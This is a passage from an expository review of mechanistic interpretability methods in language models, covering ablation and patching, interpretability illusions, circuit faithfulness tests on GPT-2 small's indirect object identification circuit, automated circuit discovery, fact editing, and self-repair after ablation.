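Saha and colleagues' controls suggest that a matrix's flexibility alone does not produce a separation. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009 and matrices fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the properly fitted ones. Pairs of tasks that do share computation scored at most 0.052 across all settings and both kinds of network.

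In larger models, Saha and colleagues measured what each block encodes but ablated nothing. They still describe content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, as dissociating "under subspace ablation". They correlated the representations of images that share content or style, used the blocks to predict activity in human visual and language cortex, and looked up nearest neighbours. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did, using an invertible matrix. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. Results for language models were broadly similar, with permutations doing much worse than the other two.

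This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues used regression to find single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, explaining about 77% and 76% of the variance. Removing either direction with the formula $x - r(r \cdot x)$ changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The blocks whose removal did affect accuracy had about 15 dimensions each. Saha and colleagues did not test whether deleting the content block harms object recognition, but they list experiments of this kind as a natural next step.

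### Directions that work without carrying the signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite mistake. Intervening on a direction can change the behaviour in just the expected way even though the intact model doesn't use that direction. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their experiments use activation patching along a direction, which overwrites the reading along $r$ with its value on another input $x^*$:

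$$x' = x + r\,(r \cdot x^* - r \cdot x)$$

A toy network copies a number to its output through three hidden units. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. On input 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1), so the output is 1. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

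On input 5, the units hold (5, 0, 5). Patching these values into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, the same output as replacing the third unit. The first unit varies with the input and the second affects the output, but patching either one alone would leave the output unchanged. Ablation can cause the same error. Deleting that direction on input 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which is also the output after zeroing the third unit.

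Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. They searched the layer-8 MLP block for a direction that, when patched, would flip the model's representation of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent. Earlier work had found that the block contributes almost nothing to the task.

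The search succeeded anyway. Patching along the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block raised it by 8%. The block's output matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its input space have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream after that layer. Patching along the direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough that the model usually chose the wrong name. After an analogous split, the reduction was still 127.5%.

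Dormant paths may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where an edit to a stored fact will work. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the weights, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Some of them had a stake, having developed distributed alignment search. They object that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the splitting test to the toy network's third unit, the true carrier. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the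 output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so they conclude that the test rejects a faithful direction.

This particular proof fails because the patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the output moves to 5 and the third unit passes. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall, although a footnote in the reply claims it would make it worse. However, the illusory direction also passes the test. The toy network's output depends only on activity along one line through the hidden space, so the part of any direction that affects the output lies along that line. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the toy network's distinctions were artificial, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

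Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They also show that the preference measure can fall by half with no visible effect, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three shifts of this size would change the answer. The model's average preference for the right name was about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% cut in its logarithm would leave about 6.5 to 1, a drop that seems too large to dismiss. The criticism is harder to answer on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair.

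The two groups agree about the network itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, also got about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream, and likewise concluded that the block holds hardly any information about name position. They disagree over whether to call the direction an illusion or a fact about geometry. Either way, a direction found by optimising for an effect will have that effect, so someone running ablations needs other evidence that the model uses the direction.

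In further searches by Wu and colleagues, patching a direction in the layer-8 attention block's output changed the answer about 48% of the time, while patching one in any single head of that block changed it 0% of the time. Together, the two heads that earlier work had singled out reached less than 20%. Because this measure counts only changed answers, a head that scores 0% may still make a small contribution, but no single head was the right size of unit to hold this information.

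### Weights, and parts that pass a signal on

Ablating the activation of a head, neuron or direction shows that a signal passes through it, but the signal may have originated elsewhere. Suppose a head copies "answer in capitals" from a user's instruction to the position where the model is writing. Ablating that head would stop the model from answering in capitals, even if earlier neurons alone recognised the instruction.

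Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to tell the two roles apart by intervening on weights. They take a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, and run the base model on the same input. The score for a part $c$ is the share of the difference between the models that the transplant restores:

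$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}{F(\text{trained},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}\right]$$

$F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points along an instruction direction. Sun and colleagues compute this direction by averaging the difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction. For comparison, they also transplanted activations by copying a part's output from the trained model.

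In Llama-3.2-3B, on the instruction to answer entirely in capitals, transplanting activations picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights picked out mostly neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but giving the base model those heads' trained weights brought little of it back. Sun and colleagues did more damage by ablating the early neurons, and restored much more of the behaviour by transplanting those neurons' weights. Tracing back from the 20 top-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them found, on average, about half of the neurons that transplanting weights had picked out. Across six instructions, the average overlap was about a third.

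So a head can be essential to a behaviour because it gathers and forwards a signal that other weights produce, and the ability isn't necessarily "in" the head whose removal does the most damage. But the method Sun and colleagues use may exaggerate the contrast between heads and neurons. They transplant all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four matrices, because in many models several heads share the other two. If training changed a head mainly in the shared matrices, its score would be too low.

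The method also needs two models with the same architecture, so it can't show where a single model's abilities came from. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based shortcut takes seconds, but it found 80% of the top neurons in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger. Sun and colleagues also limited their study to six instructions for which they could extract a reliable direction, and they call the neurons "candidate" carriers. A transplanted neuron relies on what the base model already computes, so a high score identifies a change made by training, which may be a small part of the ability.

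## Parts that are necessary and parts that are sufficient

A part is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if the model still produces the behaviour after researchers ablate everything else. A part can easily be one without the other. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a few middle-layer heads were necessary for the model to answer in capitals, but copying those heads' trained weights into a base model reproduced little of the behaviour.

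Most behaviours depend on several parts, so researchers usually test a whole circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph that carries out one coherent computation. In a transformer, an edge runs from each component to every later one, because later components read a stream that contains its output. Ablating a node directly changes the input to all later components, whereas ablating an edge directly changes the input to only one.

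A circuit is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The whole network is always sufficient and complete, so a circuit with these properties is not very informative unless it is also small.

### Two parts joined by "and" or by "or"

Suppose a behaviour depends on two parts, A and B. Either the model needs both of them, or it can manage with one.

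| What the experimenter does | The behaviour needs A and B | The behaviour needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablates A | Lost | Kept |
| Ablates B | Lost | Kept |
| Ablates A and B together | Lost | Lost |
| Keeps A and ablates everything else | Lost | Kept |
| Keeps A and B and ablates everything else | Kept | Kept |

Ablating one part at a time identifies both parts in the "and" case, where the behaviour needs both. In the "or" case, where either part is enough, it makes both look irrelevant, although the behaviour disappears when both are removed together.

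Joint ablation corrects that mistake, but it gives the same result in both columns. It would also give that result if the behaviour depended on A alone, so by itself it doesn't show that B does anything.

In the "or" case, keeping only A preserves the behaviour, which shows that A is sufficient. A researcher who stopped there might describe A as the mechanism and never notice B. In the "and" case, the behaviour is lost when only A is kept, so anyone relying on this experiment alone would dismiss A even though the behaviour depends on it.

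Testing every combination of parts would show which are necessary and which are sufficient, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, so a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the case in which contributions sum, so that each ablation removes part of the behaviour. They call the three arrangements AND, OR and ADDER gates, and compare two ways of testing one part at a time. Ordinary ablation starts from a normal run and removes a part. The other method starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and restores a part's original value. Restoring A or B alone brings the behaviour back in the "or" case but not in the "and" case. Single ablations therefore find every part of an AND gate but can miss OR gates, while single restorations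 do the reverse, and both methods find ADDER gates.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests and compare the lists. An edge found only by ablation belongs to an AND gate, and one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate. In GPT-2 small, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The sorting depends on how many edges each test keeps. If the ablation list is longer, the comparison mislabels some ADDER edges as AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the lists about equal in length.

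### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit that most later work on these questions has used as its test case. They studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model can also continue with words other than the two names.

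A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To find the heads that carry out this procedure, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a matching prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits or to a later head they were studying. This identified the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. The circuit they found has seven classes of head.

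| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
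| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Do the same as the name movers, but lower the logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when researchers ablate the name movers (the next section covers them) |

Wang and colleagues had evidence beyond ablation for the three name movers. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. When they fed a name directly to these heads, its token was among the output's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with below 20% for an average head.

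To test for sufficiency, Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at the token positions where each one acts, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, and replaced all other head outputs with their means. They took these means over prompts with three different names, separately for each template. This kept the grammar but removed the information that a name is repeated. Means over the task's own prompts would have retained that information, because one name occurs twice in each of them.

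Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same for the full model. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit with the set of heads $K$ also ablated. The three criteria are then:

$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{completeness:}\quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

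$$\text{minimality:}\quad |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K\text{, for each head } v$$

The completeness test catches the missed part in the "or" case. If a researcher claims that A is the whole circuit, setting $K$ to A leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still has B and performs normally, so the gap is large.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. Every head also passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the full model's score. The circuit was weakest on completeness. The gaps stayed small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which built $K$ head by head to make the gap as wide as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, coincidentally also 87% of the full model's score.

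A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it would have been the better choice on faithfulness alone. The smaller circuit was clearly incomplete even under the easier tests, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block running, and the 26 heads are sufficient only with those blocks in place. Ablating any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but ablating all of those after the first destroyed the behaviour. This looks like the "or" column of the table, or like many small contributions adding up.

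The circuit did lead to a prediction that if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues did this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. The rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John instead, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

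### Testing an explanation and automating the search

Sufficiency tests show that a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but researchers who propose a circuit usually also explain what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests that explanation too. The researcher specifies which property of the prompt each part's activation should depend on, then replaces the activation with its value on another prompt that shares the property. If the explanation is right, these swaps leave the behaviour intact. Ablating everything outside a circuit is the special case in which the explanation gives those parts no relevant role, so their replacement values can come from any prompt.

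Wang and colleagues had run a partial test of this kind. In their account, the duplicate token and induction heads signal where the repeated name first occurred, whatever the name is. When they gave these heads values from prompts with the repeated name in another position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did from patching the S-inhibition heads. The drop was less than 8% as large when the prompts instead had different names in the same positions.

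A head's output can reach the logits by many paths, and causal scrubbing treats each path separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test often takes too much compute to be practical.

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates the search for the circuit. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the procedure starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. It ablates each edge in turn, usually with the value from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays ablated for the rest of the search, and the edges left at the end make up the circuit.

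ACDC recovered most of a circuit that people had already traced by hand, but because it tests parts one at a time, its result depends on the search order in the "or" case, where either A or B is enough. If it ablates A first, nothing changes, so it leaves A out of the circuit. B is then essential and stays in. Starting with B would have kept A instead. Chen and colleagues measured how much the results varied by running the search under 30 random seeds. With 5,000 edges on the Mary and John task, pairs of ACDC circuits disagreed about 127 more edges on average than pairs from a version that also tested restoration. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, but removing the circuit from the version with restoration did more damage, as expected if that circuit is more complete.

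Testing each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges takes a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $m$ is the metric, $a$ an activation and $a'$ its replacement, the estimated effect is

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as a part's output moves from its original value to its replacement. This can fail. Suppose the score is the smaller of $A + B$ and 1, and parts A and B both output 1. Ablating either part to zero leaves the score at 1, but ablating both brings it to 0. Small changes to A or B from their starting values don't change the score, so both gradients are zero and attribution patching estimates no effect for either part.

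A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the original values and their replacements. As A and B fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient for each is zero over the first half of the path and one over the second, so each part gets credit for half of the score.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% for the Mary and John circuit depends on both the circuit and how Wang and colleagues tested it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* listed six choices in such a test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

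Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which best matches their claim, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating with values from random prompts instead of means lowered the score, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

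The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. More importantly, the average can be perfect even when the circuit matches the model poorly on every prompt. In the reanalysis, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

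Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by its edges should be tested on its edges. Other choices change the behaviour under study. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include the parts that make the model output a name at all.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

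- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. Shi and colleagues got their irrelevant edges by adding random paths to the circuit.

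They tested four circuits from trained networks and two from networks that a compiler had built from known programs. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. In very small transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the test for minimality. In GPT-2 small, the Mary and John circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" failed all three tests.

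A circuit can fail the equivalence test by scoring only slightly lower than the model on every prompt, because the test counts how often the circuit does better, not by how much. Passing is also uncertain evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real discrepancy.

Shi and colleagues' looser tests compared each circuit with random ones. The Mary and John circuit was more faithful than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model, so it is far from arbitrary. However, they could remove about 20% of its edges without much effect, and about 50% of the edges in the circuit that chooses years.

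One result undermines tests of necessity in particular. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, ablating either of the GPT-2 small circuits did more damage than ablating the entire model. This didn't happen when the values were zeros. A likely reason for the greater damage is that a model whose activations all come from an altered prompt answers that prompt, while a model running on a mixture of original and altered activations can end up further from the right answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage done by removing a circuit isn't enough on its own to establish the circuit's quality.

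### Benchmarks and networks with known circuits

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new search methods in their own ways on their own tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The score for a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

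$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Each search method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between $f$ and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues use a separate measure for finding only the parts that help performance.

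They also trained a network to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, following InterpBench, an earlier collection of such networks. Because they knew the true circuit, they could check each method's ranking of edges against it. They scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so guessing should score 0.5.

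| Search method | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
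| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The first two columns cover the Mary and John task. On GPT-2 small, most methods that intervene on edges do about equally well, so researchers can no longer use the field's most popular test case to tell them apart. On Qwen, averaging the gradients helps a lot.

Patching each edge separately measures what attribution patching estimates, but it did much worse on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because its long running time forced them to use fewer prompts. They also point out that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of many at once, which is the same problem as in the "or" column.

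Results on the known circuit give reason to doubt that a faithful circuit is the true one. The method that compares outputs with inputs makes no interventions and finds unfaithful circuits in both language models, but on the known circuit it ranked the true edges as well as one of the best methods did. The random ranking scored 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little. Values from corrupted prompts also gave more faithful circuits than means did, with distances of 0.03 and 0.29 respectively on GPT-2 small, but the benchmark uses values from corrupted prompts to score the circuits. On the known circuit, attribution patching did slightly better with means.

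Realistic tasks remain harder. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best distance was 0.18 on the more difficult science questions, compared with 0.01 on the Mary and John task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition built on this benchmark.

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for finding a single variable inside an activation vector, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, the subject of the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

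The compiled networks that Shi and colleagues tested come from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes a case where the true circuit is open to dispute even in such a network. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to the attention head in the second layer, supplies only the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation erases them and breaks the program.

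The ACDC paper counted this edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct under zero ablation, and gave lower scores to search methods that used resampling and left the edge out. When the later study also used resampling to define the true circuit, and adapted the methods to rank edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. So even researchers who know the whole program have to decide whether working out positions is part of the task before they can say which edges belong to the circuit. Compiled networks are also an easy test, because compilation doesn't produce the backup parts that training often does.

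### What "located" means after an editing test

If a behaviour is located in one part of a network, changing that part should be a good way to change the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts it could state correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt's subject and then restores activations. They edited the fact with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

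ROME edits a layer chosen from causal tracing results averaged over many facts, and its edits worked. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts how well edits work for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, should work best for the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing results at layer 6 and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

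Those two percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and with these the choice of layer explained much less. They also tried other aims, such as strengthening or erasing a fact. Erasing is the closest of these to ablation, and one would expect it to depend on where the fact is. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model correctly answer a corrupted prompt, an artificial task designed to resemble tracing.

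They explain that information about the subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The dormant paths that Makelov and colleagues described could also be part of the explanation.

After this result, "the fact is located in layer 6" could mean that the activations there carry the fact on its way to the output, that the model fails without that layer, or that changing its weights changes the answer. Restoration tests the first claim, ablation the second and editing the third, and none of the claims follows from the others. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where activations carry factual information, and that it helped to reveal the role of MLP blocks at the last word of the subject. But they question the common practice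 of confirming a location by editing it, because a successful edit may show only that editing works at that layer.

Their evidence covers short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently. Many researchers still assume that locating the components responsible for a behaviour shows where to change it. Zhang and colleagues organise their 2026 survey around locating these components and then manipulating them. But Hase and colleagues found that, for facts in GPT-J, always editing an MLP block in the early to middle layers would work better than using the tracing result for each fact to choose where to edit.

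## Redundancy and compensation after damage

Ablating an important part of a network sometimes has little effect. One possible reason is redundancy, where another part was already making the same contribution, which is enough by itself. Another is compensation, where later parts change their contributions after the ablation and make up some of the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

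Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to the margin between the right answer's logit and the wrong one's, for a total of 6. If the heads are redundant, ablating A lowers the margin to 3 and leaves B's contribution unchanged. The model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy does not fall. If B compensates, its contribution rises after A is ablated, for example to 5.5, which keeps the margin close to its original value. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can ablate A again while freezing B's output at its value in the intact model. This lowers the margin from 5.5 to 3 if B was compensating, and makes no difference if the heads were only redundant.

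### Early head pruning

In 2019, Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time and found that most had little effect on its scores. Removing the heads with the largest attention weights did not necessarily do the most damage. That year, Voita and colleagues attached a learnable on-off mask to each head and added a training penalty that pushed the model to rely on fewer heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) report in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that both groups could remove a majority of heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

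Those heads may still have contributed to the models' performance. Voita and colleagues' models could adapt while they lost heads, and Michel and colleagues' one-at-a-time removals could miss heads that compensate for each other. A score alone also doesn't show whether the remaining heads worked as before or changed what they did.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues looked at the remaining heads. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, they ablated the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and found that other heads then contributed more. They called these backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment on its own prompts. Ablating the name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their intact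 outputs then cost the model a further 0.57 of margin, so this is compensation. (The cost is smaller than the rise of 1.11 in their contribution, presumably because still other parts adjust in turn.)

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which encourages redundancy, was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts.

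For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts every later layer that uses the output. McGrath and colleagues therefore recomputed the direct effect of each later layer after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, and they named this after the Hydra, the mythical beast that grew new heads. The late MLP blocks, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

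At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variation in the response. Nearly all of the response to that ablation came from MLP blocks, so the Hydra metaphor fits that layer poorly.

These results show that compensation doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. It is unclear why language models learn to compensate, since nobody removes their layers in ordinary use and spare capacity for that event seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break parts of the network and so reward robustness.

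### Copy suppression

A head that lowers the logit of the right answer can produce self-repair without being a backup for another component. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what one such head does in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Wang and colleagues had listed it among the negative name movers because it lowers the logit of the right name on the Mary and John task.

This helps on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", since words often recur. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In a sample McDougall and colleagues took of the completions that the head improved most, 80% fitted this pattern. They then ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's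 whole direct effect. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of that effect.

After the name movers are ablated on the Mary and John task, they no longer predict the right name, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the margin for the right name falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin changed, and found that two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. The backup heads, by contrast, had no large negative effect in the intact model and started to promote the right name after the ablation.

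### Single heads on ordinary text

All of this evidence came from narrow tasks or from ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. They used resample ablation and defined the repair on each token as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

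where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head that contributes 0.5 goes and the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many attention heads in later layers, across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the damage from removing the head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, and they described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

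One of them is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling repairs more than half of the damage without any change in the other parts. This also explains why some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair, since that model runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel and only the normalisation comes after them. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average,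 but warn that the figure is rough.

The other mechanism is a finer-grained version of the MLP response in Chinchilla. A few neurons counteract the head's contribution, and do so less once the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block often repaired a tenth of a head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

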